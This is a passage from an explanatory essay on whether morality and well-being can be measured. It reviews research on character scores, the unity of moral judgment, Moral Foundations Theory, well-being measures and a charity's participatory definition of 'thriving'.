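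Brain scans aren't much better at measuring how good a person is. In a study of 1,105 people, no measure of brain structure accounted for more than about 6 percent of the variation in any personality trait. Altruistic kidney donors differ from other people in the average size of the right amygdala, a part of the brain involved in responding to fear, by 0.93 standard deviations. Psychologists consider that a large difference, but the two groups overlap by about 65 percent, so classifying people by amygdala size would put many donors and non-donors in the wrong group.

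### Do the virtues go together?

A single score is more useful if people who have one virtue tend to have the others. In Helzer's study, people's ratings of themselves on the six traits correlated between .17 and .68, with an average of .45. The team found one general factor that accounted for 57 percent of the variance. This adds little to the correlations themselves, because if six scores all correlated .45 with one another, the main factor would account for

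(1 + 5 × .45) / 6 = 54 percent.

Two of the six traits, "moral concern" and "general morality", were also broad by design, so they were bound to overlap with the rest. The four specific virtues had an average correlation of about .42, but compassion and temperance correlated at only .17.

A correlation of .45 is compatible with many people having mixed characters. If scores follow a bell curve, about 35 of every 100 people who are above average in compassion would be below average in fairness. The true figure could be higher or lower, because people with a high opinion of themselves may claim every virtue, which would inflate the correlation, while careless answers would lower it.

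Helzer and colleagues also tested whether acquaintances agreed with a person about which of the four specific virtues were that person's strongest and weakest. The average correlation was .73, but much of this arises because nearly everyone is rated higher on compassion than on temperance. After the team subtracted the average person's pattern, the correlation was .32, close to the .36 for overall character. A friend who knows roughly how good someone is therefore also has some idea of which virtues are that person's strongest, and a single score leaves this information out.

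The virtues seem to correlate strongly enough for an average to be meaningful in a large study, but the correlation is too weak for an employer who has seen an applicant be kind to assume that she is honest.

### Narrowing the question to compassion or honesty

In a supplement to their paper, Sun and Schwitzgebel apply the same tests to compassion and honesty. They find that most of the problems shrink but few disappear.

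People disagree much less about specific traits, such as honesty and compassion, than about whether an act is moral. Kant thought it was wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, while consequentialists generally think such a lie is permissible or even required, but both would largely agree that the lie is dishonest. Cultures may likewise disagree about whether a person has to stop for a beggar, but stopping is nearly always more compassionate than walking past.

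Scoring a single virtue also requires fewer choices of weights than scoring morality as a whole. Suppose that morality consists of four virtues and that each virtue has four parts. A researcher scoring only compassion has to choose three weights, since the four must add up to 1. She has to choose 15 to score morality, three for each virtue and three more to weigh the virtues against one another.

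Those three weights can still be hard to choose. One philosopher's account of honesty includes telling the truth, not stealing, following fair rules, keeping reasonable promises and giving people the full facts. It is unclear how to score the honesty of someone who is careful to tell the truth but steals stationery. It is also unclear whether someone who cares deeply about others but rarely acts on it is more compassionate than someone who helps without feeling much.

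The same act can mean different things in different places. Researchers have tested honesty by handing in "lost" wallets and recording whether anyone emailed the owner. In a collectivist culture, keeping the wallet safe until the owner comes back for it may be a better sign of integrity than emailing.

Helzer's figures suggest that narrowing a moral concept makes it easier to define but not always easier to see in someone. People and their acquaintances agreed less about compassion (.15) and honesty (.20) than about overall character (.36). Part of the gap arises because shorter scales contain more random error, and the self-ratings of honesty were especially unreliable. But a gap remains after a standard correction for such error, with figures of about .20 for compassion, .32 for honesty and .42 for overall character.

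### More modest aims

Sun and Schwitzgebel don't want psychologists to stop measuring morality. They suggest three ways to claim less:

- Name the standard. A researcher can report "commonsense morality in North America in 2023, as an equal average of these virtues", without claiming that it is the true morality.
- Measure one virtue, one act or one role. To find out whether a philosophy class leads students to eat less meat, a researcher only has to record what they eat.
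- Study people's moral opinions and perceptions. Prisoners' high ratings of themselves are poor evidence of their kindness but good evidence of how they see themselves.

They also recommend that researchers engage with a range of moral traditions, state the values behind a measure, make it easy to interpret, and consider what is at stake before acting on a score. Stating the values would take almost no effort and would prevent a good deal of confusion.

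### Misuse and gaming

After reviewing workplace research that used measures of character, Cohen and Morse (2014) wrote that organisations should avoid people low in moral character. Sun and Schwitzgebel expect any practical measure of overall morality to have at best a small to medium correlation with how moral people actually are. If the correlation were .30, and scores and actual morality both followed a bell curve, an employer who accepted the higher-scoring half of applicants would make many mistakes. About 40 percent of those accepted would be from the less moral half, and about 40 percent of those rejected would be from the more moral half.

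The figures would get worse once applicants knew about the test. Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If a university gave points for volunteering, more applicants would volunteer for the points, and hours of volunteering would become a weaker sign of kindness. Sun and Schwitzgebel advise making measures easy to interpret, which adds to this problem because applicants could more easily tell which answers score well. They accept this but say nobody should use the scores to judge individuals.

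Gaming can also change what people care about. The Prindle Institute (2023) calls this danger value capture, in which people start aiming for a good score instead of trying to be good. A woman who visits a lonely neighbour because it counts towards her score may stop visiting once she has enough points.

Even a perfect moralometer would raise problems. An employer who rejected an applicant for bad character might be punishing him for things he had not done yet. Character may also be a private matter that nobody should measure without the person's consent.

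### The case for measuring anyway

People already judge each other's character when they hire, vote or go on a first date. These judgements are often inaccurate and sometimes racist, so even a mediocre test of character might be an improvement.

Sun and Schwitzgebel have two replies. First, people often know that their first impressions could be wrong, but they may trust a number that looks scientific and stop looking for further evidence. Second, employers who judge informally make different mistakes, so a person misjudged by one can apply to another. If every employer used the same test, they would all misjudge the same people.

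The second reply depends on how much the mistakes in informal judgments vary. When employers share a racial stereotype, they already reject its victims nearly every time, and a test without that bias could help those applicants. But an employer doesn't need to know how good an applicant is overall. A bank hiring a cashier wants to know whether she will steal, and a narrower measure of that would be more useful and easier to check.

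Measuring overall goodness is much easier to justify in research on groups. Suppose that goodness correlates .30 with happiness and .30 with a questionnaire score. If the errors in the score are unrelated to happiness, the score and happiness will correlate about .30 × .30 = .09. A correlation that small is useless for judging any one person, but a study of about 1,000 people would have a good chance of detecting it.

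Errors in how people rate their own goodness may well be related to their happiness. Cheerful people might rate themselves generously on everything, which would make goodness and happiness appear linked even if they weren't. A larger sample would not fix this. Ratings by acquaintances help because they don't depend on the person's own mood. Sun and her colleagues found that people with a better reputation for common virtues tended to report being happier. However, acquaintances may still give cheerful people too much credit.

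## Is moral judgment one thing?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the psychologist Thalia Wheatley argued in papers from 2012 and 2014 that "moral judgment" is a name for many different mental acts that share no distinctive feature. Researchers usually assume that two people who rate a friend's morals are making the same kind of judgment, even if they use different standards. If Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley are right, studying moral judgment as a whole poses much the same problem as studying goodness as a whole.

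### Looking for a common feature

A shared name doesn't show that the things it covers belong together. *Are there “Moral” Judgments?* (Sackris and Larsen, 2023) quotes Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley's test, under which a group is unified only if its members share a feature that supports important generalisations about what is distinctive of them. Gold would pass because all gold has the same atomic number, which helps explain its density and melting point. Objects that weigh less than a kilogram also share a feature, but almost nothing else follows from it.

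A unifying feature would have to be present in all moral judgments and absent from other judgments. The table lists four candidates, with an example of each way they can fail.

| Possible common feature | A moral judgment that seems to lack it | Another judgment that seems to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Content: someone gets hurt | Condemning sex between unmarried adults | Warning a friend about an icy step |
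| Feeling: anger | Being disgusted by incest | Being furious with a slow computer |
| Function: regulating how people treat each other | Condemning contact with an unclean object | Criticising someone's table manners |
| Brain process: activity in areas linked to emotion | Approving of a rescue after calm calculation | Finding a smell unpleasant |

Sackris and Larsen think that content can't unify moral judgments because people can moralise almost anything, including diet. They also reject the reply that "moral" is vague only in borderline cases, like "bald". Everyone agrees that a man with no hair is bald, they say, but people disagree even about central moral cases, since some perpetrators of genocide have considered it virtuous. This answer seems to confuse disagreement about a moral verdict with disagreement about whether something is a moral matter. A perpetrator who calls a massacre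 virtuous and a survivor who calls it evil both treat it as a moral matter.

Their evidence about the brain is better. Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people who were thinking about a runaway trolley that would kill five people. Areas linked to emotion were relatively more active when the only way to save the five was to push someone off a bridge, while areas linked to reasoning were more active when flipping a switch would divert the trolley towards one person. Other research suggests that positive and negative moral verdicts rely on separate systems, and that many of the brain areas used in moral judgment are also used for non-moral tasks, such as working out what someone intended. Greene came to think that, at the level of mental processes, moral judgment is not a natural kind, meaning a category that scientists can use to explain things.

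These findings are evidence against a single "moral centre" in the brain. But as Sackris and Larsen accept, the findings don't show that moral judgments have nothing in common. A person can judge how far away a church is by looking at its tower or by listening to its bell. The processes differ, but both judgments are about distance.

### The comparison with memory

*The Disunity of Morality* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 2017) compares morality with memory, which philosophers and psychologists used to treat as one thing but now divide into several kinds. Remembering that a bat is a mammal uses semantic memory, remembering seeing a bat yesterday uses episodic memory, and knowing how to ride a bicycle uses procedural memory. Some memories are about the future, such as remembering that you have a meeting tomorrow.

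The patient H.M. had brain lesions that severely impaired his episodic memory but left his semantic and procedural memory largely intact. Sinnott-Armstrong says that while researchers lumped all kinds of memory together, neuroscientists could never find its neural basis and psychologists couldn't make reliable generalisations about it. Both made progress once they studied the kinds separately, and he expects the same for morality.

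H.M.'s case is stronger evidence than Greene's scans. It showed that a person can lose one kind of memory and keep others, whereas the scans showed only which brain areas were more active during which dilemma. A comparable moral case would be a patient who still condemned cruelty but no longer saw anything wrong with cheating. A second patient with the opposite pattern would strengthen the evidence further.

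Memory researchers also had good replacements for the broad concept, such as episodic and procedural memory, which each have their own patterns to study. In morality, researchers have separated personal from impersonal dilemmas, positive from negative verdicts, and harm from impurity. The same judgment can be classified in all three ways, and it isn't clear which of these divisions, if any, is like the one between episodic and procedural memory. The memory example shows that splitting a familiar mental category can be useful, but researchers need separate evidence that moral judgment divides, and where.

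### Kumar's reply

Kumar (2015) replies in *Moral judgment as a natural kind* by looking for unity in how people think about the wrongs they condemn. His main evidence comes from a task that the psychologist Eliot Turiel and his collaborators developed. Researchers describe a typical moral violation, such as stealing, and a typical breach of convention, such as chewing gum in class. They ask participants how serious each one is, whether it would be wrong elsewhere, whether it would still be wrong if an authority allowed it, and why it is wrong.

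Children as young as three treat moral and conventional violations differently. In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris recounts Turiel's interview with a five-year-old boy who thought hitting would be wrong even at a school that allowed it. He thought children could go naked on warm days if the rules let them.

Drawing on this research and later studies of adults, Kumar concludes that people typically think of moral wrongs as:

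- serious, so that they tend to override other concerns;
- general, so that they are also wrong in other places and times;
- independent of authority, so that nobody's permission makes them acceptable;
- objective, so that if two people disagree about them, at least one must be mistaken.

A moral judgment can lack one of these features and still count as moral. Kumar therefore treats moral judgment much like a cluster concept, but he adds that the features tend to occur together because of how the mind works. He compares them to the traits of a biological species, which usually occur together because of common descent, although individual animals vary. The features of moral judgment may occur together because of the emotions children feel as they learn about right and wrong.

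A 1985 experiment by Judith Smetana supports this idea. She told young children that an action with a made-up name, such as "piggling", was wrong both at home and at school. The children tended to infer that piggling was serious and would be wrong even if an authority allowed it. They may have just noticed that rules that apply everywhere tend to be important, but that would still mean that people expect the features to go together.

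#### Cases that don't fit

Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley imagine a teacher who tells a child to lie as part of a lesson about trust. Some people would say that the teacher's instruction makes the lie permissible, so the wrongness of lying seems to depend on authority. Kumar answers that the child has a duty to obey the teacher, that this duty doesn't depend on anyone's permission, and that authority affects only what the duty requires.

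This reply may also apply to school dress codes. A pupil who thinks it wrong to wear pyjamas to school could be relying on a general duty to follow the school's rules. The dress code would then be as independent of authority as the ban on lying, but Kumar needs the two to differ.

The whipping study by Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues is a more direct challenge. About 10 percent of participants said it was permissible for an officer to whip a negligent subordinate in 2004, but more than half said it was permissible 300 years ago. So whipping seems to be a serious wrong that doesn't generalise to other times. Kumar suggests that participants may have thought whipping was bad in both periods but that the need for discipline once outweighed this. He adds that moral rules only have to be more general than conventions, and that a few exceptions can't refute a claim about what usually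 happens.

How objective people take a moral judgment to be also varies with the issue and with who disagrees. In a study by Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley, people tended to think that anyone who disagreed with them about robbery or cheating must be wrong, but they tended not to think this about abortion or euthanasia. In another study, participants in the United States and Singapore considered a man who kills his child because he finds the child unattractive. They were less likely to say that someone who approved of the killing must be mistaken if that person belonged to a remote Amazonian culture, and less likely still if he was an extraterrestrial.

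Kumar also relied on research suggesting that psychopaths struggle to distinguish moral from conventional wrongs. A single impairment that disrupted several of the features at once would suggest that they share a mechanism. Sackris reports that a later team could not replicate the original finding, and that a 2020 review found no consistent evidence that psychopaths' moral judgments are impaired. The psychopathy research therefore gives Kumar much less support, though the later results don't show that the features occur separately in other people.

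Sackris and Larsen say that Kumar's definition also covers too much. Galileo's judgment that the Earth goes round the sun was serious, general, objective and independent of authority, but it wasn't moral. The rule against touching a hot stove seems to have the same features. But Kumar is trying to distinguish moral judgments from other judgments about how people should treat one another. Galileo's judgment was not about how anyone should behave, and the stove rule mainly protects the child who follows it.

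Their example of Mormons who occasionally have a hot drink, despite their church's rule against it, is harder for Kumar to explain. The rule applies only to members, depends on religious authority, and may not seem very serious. Kumar accepts that a clear moral judgment lacking several of the features he proposes would count against his view. To tell whether this is such a case, researchers would need to ask Mormons whether they regard the rule as moral or as a condition of belonging to the church.

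Sackris also argues that if people distinguished moral from conventional wrongs, their brains should process the two differently. The one study he knows of that looked for such a difference found that both kinds of judgment used largely the same brain areas. This is evidence against Turiel's idea of separate mental systems, but much weaker evidence against Kumar, because people can tell odd numbers from even ones without a separate brain area for odd numbers.

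Kumar's four features seem to go together in judgments about violence and theft. He admits that researchers should also test judgments about loyalty, honour and purity, and that it would be a serious problem for his theory if the features didn't go together in those judgments.

### Moral Foundations Theory

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues have tried to list the different things people moralise. According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, they draw on research in anthropology to make the empirical claim that morality is broad and varied, and they oppose a long tradition of reducing it to a single value, usually justice or care. Their original theory had five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

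Their first questionnaire, with 30 items, did not work equally well everywhere. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, reports that the five-part model failed in a study of 27 countries. Another study, in Iran and the United States, did not find measurement invariance, the condition that people with the same values would give the same answers in both countries. Without it, a difference in average scores may only show that people understood the questions differently.

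The questionnaire's wording was also a problem. Some items asked people to judge a statement, while others asked how relevant a consideration was to right and wrong. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed answers from 464,229 people and found that the model fitted much better when it accounted for these two types of item. Some answers had therefore correlated because of the format of the questions rather than people's values.

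#### Dividing fairness

*Morality beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) introduced a questionnaire that divides fairness into equality and proportionality. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Suppose two people earn $80 together, one by working six hours and the other by working two. Under equality, each gets $40; under proportionality, the first gets $60 and the second $20, and a single fairness score would not show which split a person thinks is fair.

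Atari and colleagues reviewed the literature, then wrote statements for all six proposed foundations. In their first study, participants responded to all of these statements and then completed the original questionnaire. The final version has 36 statements, six for each foundation, and people rate from 1 to 5 how well each one describes them. The project covered 25 populations and seven languages, and one of its studies tested the six-part model in 19 countries. According to the 2026 review, the new questionnaire performed better than the old one.

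The table's descriptions of the six foundations are based on definitions in *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions*, a 2025 study of dishonesty between groups. The alphas, which show how consistently people answered the statements for each foundation, come from *The immorality of too much money*, a 2025 study that used the questionnaire in 20 countries.

| Foundation | What a high scorer cares about | Alpha in Argentina | Alpha in Belgium |
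|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting people from harm | .86 | .88 |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | .84 | .88 |
| Proportionality | Rewards and punishments that people deserve | .70 | .68 |
| Loyalty | Putting one's own group first | .78 | .82 |
| Authority | Respect for hierarchy and order | .77 | .73 |
| Purity | Cleanliness and sacredness | .68 | .68 |

Rearranging the formula for alpha gives the average correlation *r* between two of the six statements for a foundation:

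*r* = alpha / (6 − 5 × alpha).

In Belgium, consistency is about .55 for the care statements but only .26 for the purity statements. The purity statements still have something in common, but a person's purity score is much less precise than their care score. Low consistency could also mean that purity itself has several parts. A person might value religious holiness without caring much about cleanliness.

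#### What the six scores can show

Atari and colleagues wrote their statements to fit six foundations, so their results support that division without showing that six is the right number. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (2026) notes that researchers have also explored liberty, honour and ownership as possible foundations. A questionnaire that doesn't ask about honour can't show whether honour is a separate concern. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), Atari's team acknowledges that its participants were educated enough to complete a survey online, so the results may not apply to the rest of each country's population.

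Some researchers combine parts of the profile into one score. The study of dishonesty, for example, averages loyalty, authority and purity into a score for "binding" morality. This score may be useful for research on group membership, but like other composites it can be the same for quite different people, such as a patriot with no interest in purity and a religious hermit.

The questionnaire also doesn't settle whether moral judgment is one thing, because it compares what different people say they value and doesn't show how any one of them decides that an act is wrong. In a survey, a love of novels might be almost unrelated to a love of biographies, even though people read both in much the same way. Six separate values could likewise feed into a single process of moral judgment.

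### Does harm underlie all the foundations?

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues think that a single process produces moral judgments. In their theory of dyadic morality, people judge an act by comparing it with a template in which someone intentionally harms a vulnerable victim. The more harm they perceive, the more immoral the act seems, even if the harm isn't real.

*The theory of dyadic morality* points out that people have seen harm in vaccination, dishonour and reading Harry Potter. It also quotes a book by Dr Kellogg, known for the cereal, which claimed that masturbation had done more damage to humanity than plague, war or smallpox. A modern researcher might class his objection as a concern about purity, but Kellogg presented it as one about health.

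In his best-known experiments, Haidt tried to remove harm from the acts people judged. In a 1993 study, he and his colleagues told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States about offensive acts with no obvious victim, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Students at elite universities mostly treated these acts as matters of convention or personal preference, while most other participants condemned them morally. Among those who condemned them, emotional reactions predicted judgments better than beliefs about harm did.

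Haidt later asked students about a brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Many still called it wrong after the interviewer had answered their objections about harm, and some admitted they couldn't explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that people often reach a verdict by intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

Other psychologists questioned whether participants accepted that the acts were harmless. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the incest experiment, many participants didn't believe that the siblings would escape harm. Readers who are told that nothing bad happened may still think the siblings took a terrible risk.

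Gray's team also tested whether people invent victims after judging an act wrong. If they do, they should find fewer victims when they have less time to think. In a 2014 experiment, people under time pressure were more likely to say that supposedly harmless wrongs had victims. This suggests that people perceive harm quickly, but it doesn't show that perceiving harm causes them to condemn the act. They might also quickly feel that an act is wrong and therefore assume it has a victim.

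Gray and his colleagues also object that the classic stories about impurity are very strange. Sex between siblings is much rarer than a punch in the face, so a difference in how people react to them may be due to strangeness, not impurity. A better experiment would compare acts that are equally unusual and equally serious.

People who think morality has several foundations reply that Gray can explain every case only because he uses "harm" so broadly. If harm includes damage to a flag's honour or a person's soul, almost any objection can count as a perception of harm. The different concerns would then reappear as different kinds of harm, such as physical injury and dishonour.

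There is some evidence that people react differently to harm and impurity. *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others* reviews research that links harmful acts with anger and impure acts with disgust. People sometimes say harmful acts disgust them too, but this reaction may be closer to anger than to the disgust they feel at impurity.

Other results suggest that different judgments share part of a process. *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions* combines experiments on dishonesty with earlier ones on judgments of harm. In both, the effect of disgusted faces depended in a similar way on how sensitive participants were to disgust, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two. They warn that any strong emotion might have had the same effect. They also cite evidence that the brain uses different networks to judge harm and dishonesty, so the similarity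 may arise only late in the process.

### Which results would settle it

Each theory makes claims that researchers could test more directly than they have so far:

| Research | Result that would favour one kind | Result that would favour several |
|---|---|---|
| Change how harmful an act seems, and nothing else | Condemnation of assault and of impurity changes by a similar amount | Condemnation of assault changes, but condemnation of impurity hardly does |
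| Use Turiel's task for disloyal, disrespectful and impure acts | Kumar's four features go together in every case | They go together for violence and theft but not for the others |
| Study people with brain injuries | All kinds of moral judgment suffer together | One kind suffers while the others survive |

The first row would test Gray's theory and the second would test Kumar's, and the results could differ. Kumar doesn't say which acts people regard as moral violations, so his theory is compatible with six foundations. People might have six different concerns but think of every violation as serious, general, objective and independent of authority. Moral judgments would then share a form but vary in content.

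The evidence that moral judgment involves several concerns seems fairly good, but the evidence that each has its own mental process is much weaker. Researchers can report results for each concern separately without settling that dispute. If an experiment makes people condemn impurity more harshly but doesn't change how they judge theft, an average across both would suggest a small effect on "moral judgment" and hide the fact that only judgments of impurity changed.

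### What people value and what is good

Even a perfect list of foundations would only describe what people care about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* notes that some philosophers consider such research irrelevant to how people ought to live, because no statement about what is the case implies what ought to be. For example, if most people in a country valued obedience to authority, that would not settle whether they should obey a particular order.

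In *Moral psychology and the unity of morality*, Quigley (2015) accepts that conservatives moralise loyalty, authority and purity more than liberals do. But he argues that these matter morally only when they promote welfare, especially by preventing harm, and that conservatives are implicitly committed to this view. Quigley's claim is about which considerations should count, whereas Gray's theory is about how people reach their verdicts, so either could be right if the other were wrong.

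The foundation scores therefore don't measure how good someone is. Someone with a high loyalty score says loyalty matters to them but may still betray their friends. A very loyal person may help a friend cover up a crime. A researcher would have to decide when loyalty is a virtue before treating the score as a measure of goodness.

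## Well-being and who chooses its parts

A well-being score is a claim about how good someone's life is for that person, so researchers who measure well-being need a view about what is good for people, or a way to find out whose view to use. By contrast, researchers can ask people about their moral foundations without deciding which values are right.

### Theories of well-being and their measures

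Hedonic theories hold that only pleasure and pain matter to well-being. Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well if she gets what she wants. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, divided these theories further and matched each type of well-being to a questionnaire.

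| Type of well-being | What counts | What people rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic | Pleasant and unpleasant feelings | How much they typically feel pleased, worried, calm or bored |
| Life satisfaction | Being satisfied with life as a whole | Statements such as "I like how my life is going" |
| Desire fulfilment | Getting what one wants | How far they have fulfilled the six desires that matter most to them |
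| Eudaimonia | Goods such as virtue, friendship and creativity | Whether, for example, they have realised their creative or intellectual potential |
| "Rich and Sexy" | Goods such as wealth, beauty, sex and status | How much of these goods they have |

The same person can do well on one measure of well-being and badly on another. Margolis and colleagues imagine an underachiever who loves sitcoms and has a very pleasant life, but few friends and no accomplishments. A monk who whips himself may be completely satisfied with a life that contains a lot of pain.

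Psychologists have proposed many other lists. *Measuring well being* (2017) describes one model that adds social well-being, another that adds personal growth and religiosity, and a popular five-component model by Martin Seligman. Similar words often have different meanings in different models.

### How closely the measures agree

Margolis and colleagues gave the questionnaires to 1,213 people in three online studies, although one study left out desire fulfilment. They corrected the correlations for random error by dividing each one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, if two scales have reliabilities of .93 and .78, a raw correlation of .53 becomes

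.53 / √(.93 × .78) = .62.

These are the corrected correlations:

| | Hedonic | Life satisfaction | Desire fulfilment | Eudaimonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | .79 | | | |
| Desire fulfilment | .71 | .77 | | |
| Eudaimonia | .62 | .72 | .66 | |
| Rich and Sexy | .50 | .54 | .58 | .56 |

People who do well on one measure usually do well on the others, and a single factor accounts for about 72 percent of the variance in the five corrected scores. But no two measures are interchangeable, even after the correction. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .62 means that about 29 of every 100 people in the top half for hedonic well-being would be in the bottom half for eudaimonia.

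The choice of measure matters much more for some research questions than for others. The next table shows how four characteristics correlate with each type of well-being.

| | Hedonic | Life satisfaction | Desire fulfilment | Eudaimonia | Rich and Sexy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being in a relationship | .17 | .29 | .24 | .19 | .30 |
| Personal income | .16 | .18 | .19 | .12 | .26 |
| Open-mindedness | .12 | .07 | .07 | .45 | .21 |
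| Psychopathy | −.28 | −.26 | −.26 | −.40 | −.01 |

People with partners are somewhat better off on every measure. Open-minded people are clearly better off only on eudaimonia. People with psychopathic traits are worse off on every measure except wealth, beauty, sex and status.

The measures may also agree partly because people rated themselves on all five, even beauty and wealth. People who tend to present themselves in a good light scored higher on all five.

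Even perfect agreement between measures of well-being would not show which theory of well-being is right. If hedonists are right, a friendless man who enjoys every day has a good life, even if such people are rare. Correlations across people also don't show how a change such as a pay rise would affect any one of them.

### Can anyone compare whole lives?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in his book *Valuing Health* that well-being isn't measurable, at least in the way science and policy require. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova replies in *Is Well-being Measurable after All?* that his argument depends on a demanding idea of well-being and a low opinion of existing questionnaires. She thinks neither justifies so much doubt.

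Alexandrova, in *Is Well-being a Number?*, a blog post about her own book, sets out a related argument. She had attributed it to Hausman in the book, but says in the post that this seems to have been a mistake. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Well-being includes several goods, such as health, love, friendship and achievement.
2. How much of each good a person needs depends on her history and identity, and on how the goods fit together in her life.
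3. A scale that compares people has to combine the goods by the same rule for everyone.
4. So no such scale measures a person's well-being as a whole.

She compares well-being to a stew, which doesn't always taste better with more of one ingredient. Suppose a lonely widower and a novelist who needs solitude both start spending an extra evening a week with friends. An index that adds a point for time with friends would raise both scores, though the novelist may be worse off.

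A measure of well-being would need separate weights for each person, which might change as that person's life changed, whereas the earlier example of honesty and kindness needed only one weight for everybody. A life-satisfaction question lets people weigh the goods for themselves, but two people who both answer "7 out of 10" may have used different standards, as with ratings of moral character.

Alexandrova accepts the argument when it concerns a person's all-things-considered well-being. She thinks science should instead measure the well-being of a certain kind of person in certain circumstances, using what she calls a mid-level theory. Her example is unaccompanied refugee children in Europe. They differ, but nearly all need safety, sustenance and care, and a child who lacks these is measurably badly off.

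The example is convincing partly because it is extreme. Comparing a hungry child in a safe hostel with a well-fed child in a dangerous one still requires weighing food against safety. Alexandrova, replying to a reader who raised a similar problem, said that once researchers have specified the kind of person and the context, they can make a non-arbitrary choice of the parts and the rule for combining them. That seems more likely for refugee children than for adults in general, but the refugee example doesn't give such a rule.

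Hausman's approach to health avoids some of this difficulty. According to Alexandrova, he thinks the dimensions of health should be chosen and combined according to public value rather than each person's private well-being. Under either approach, someone has to decide what the public values or what refugee children need.

### Three ways to make the value judgment

Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*, treat well-being as a thick concept and describe three options for a researcher who wants to measure it:

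| Option | What the researcher does | When it may be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Treat it as a technical term | Defines "well-being" for the study and drops the claim that it is good | The research is theoretical and far from any application |
| Decide in-house | Argues for a definition from her own values or those of her discipline | The result would be the same on any reasonable definition |
| Decide with those affected | Shares the choice with the people whose lives the research may change | The research is close to policy |

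The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended something like the technical-term option. He thought a scientist could report that an animal is anaemic by an agreed definition without saying that anaemia is bad. Alexandrova and Fabian say that well-being researchers rarely defend this option openly, but often choose a definition because it suits their data or because earlier studies used it.

Alexandrova and Fabian object that a technical definition doesn't stay technical once governments use the results. For example, British research on life satisfaction found that mental illness was its strongest determinant and recommended more cognitive behavioural therapy. They warn that such advice can lead to coercion if a government makes therapy a condition of unemployment benefit. A researcher who said she had only defined a term would be avoiding responsibility for a foreseeable use of her work.

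Researchers who decide among themselves what well-being includes admit that they are making a value judgment. Some economists, for example, defend life satisfaction as democratic because people can judge their lives by whatever matters to them. Alexandrova and Fabian reply that nobody asked those people whether life satisfaction was the right thing to measure, or whether a scale from 1 to 10 could capture it. An expert's thoughtful definition may still fail to reflect the values of the people she studies.

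The figures from Margolis and colleagues help to show when the choice of definition matters. A researcher would find that people with partners are better off under almost any definition, though the size of the effect would vary, but conclusions about whether open-minded people are better off depend on the definition chosen.

Alexandrova and Fabian recommend co-production, in which researchers, service users and practitioners share power over how well-being is defined and measured. They divide the work using Bradburn and colleagues' three steps. People with experience of poverty know most about what belongs in the concept and what it is like to fill in the forms. Academics know the theories and how to build a scale, while charity staff know which procedures will work in practice. Everyone can still comment on every step.

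### How Turn2us defined "thriving"

Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, gives grants to people in financial difficulty and helps them claim benefits. It wanted to know what "thriving" means for its clients and how to tell whether its work helps them thrive. Alexandrova and Fabian joined the project as academic experts.

In the opening survey, run in the charity's newsletter, about 1,550 clients ranked descriptions of thriving that matched different academic theories. They ranked satisfying one's desires and expressing one's personality low. They cared more about their state of mind, but put purpose and freedom from anxiety well above being in a good mood.

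A working group of four people with experience of financial hardship, five members of staff and three academics interviewed one another. The charity paid the people with experience of hardship the London Living Wage. The academics looked for themes in 23 interviews and asked the group to criticise the themes they found.

The group workshopped its draft with the charity's board and then with 12 more people who had experienced hardship. Most of their suggestions were about the wording rather than the parts of the theory.

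The charity published the report and asked newsletter readers whether it matched their experience. The average answer was about 4 out of 5, but only 17 people replied.

Turn2us, in *Thriving* (2021), compares the result to a tree:

| Part of thriving | Part of the tree | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Practical means | Roots | Money, health, support, time to think and plan |
| Justice | Soil | Freedom from racism and domestic violence, less stigma about unemployment |
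| Process | Trunk and branches | Finding out what work, friends and way of life suit you |
| Outcomes | Leaves and flowers | Close relationships, control over one's life, competence, purpose, peace of mind |

The tree model works like a profile of a person's well-being. If a woman has enough money but her neighbours abuse her because of her race, the profile suggests that she needs justice more than another grant.

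The group rejected the academics' early diagrams as too technical and chose the tree, although the tree combines several theories without explaining why they belong together. The group also found the standard questionnaires unsuitable. Surveys of what people are able to do and be were too long for someone in urgent need of money. Turn2us had already tried life-satisfaction questions and found that the answers barely reflected the effects of its help.

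One member gave another reason to distrust life satisfaction as a measure. She would have called herself satisfied while living with an abusive husband, and she saw how bad her life had been only after she left him. Her case also counts against simply asking people what thriving means to them, because her answer might have been different before the divorce. Discussion with others can help, though they may be wrong too.

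#### What remains in dispute

The academics coded the interviews themselves after the other members declined the work, which meant reading about 80,000 words of transcripts. The academics think it would have been a poor use of those members' time. Some advocates of co-production would say that leaving the coding to academics disqualifies the project.

A more serious worry concerns one of the main findings, that people in hardship said little about happiness or pleasure. One of the two academics who coded the interviews had already published a theory in which he argued against defining well-being by moods or life satisfaction. He also managed the project and took part in the interviews. The team made its data public so that others could check the coding, but acknowledged that his views might have influenced what people said in the first place.

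It is also unclear how many clients the group spoke for. Turn2us recruited from a list of people interested in such projects, and sometimes removed those who had been dismissive or domineering. This probably improved the discussions but may have kept out some of the angriest clients. The 17 replies to the closing survey are too few to show whether other clients agreed.

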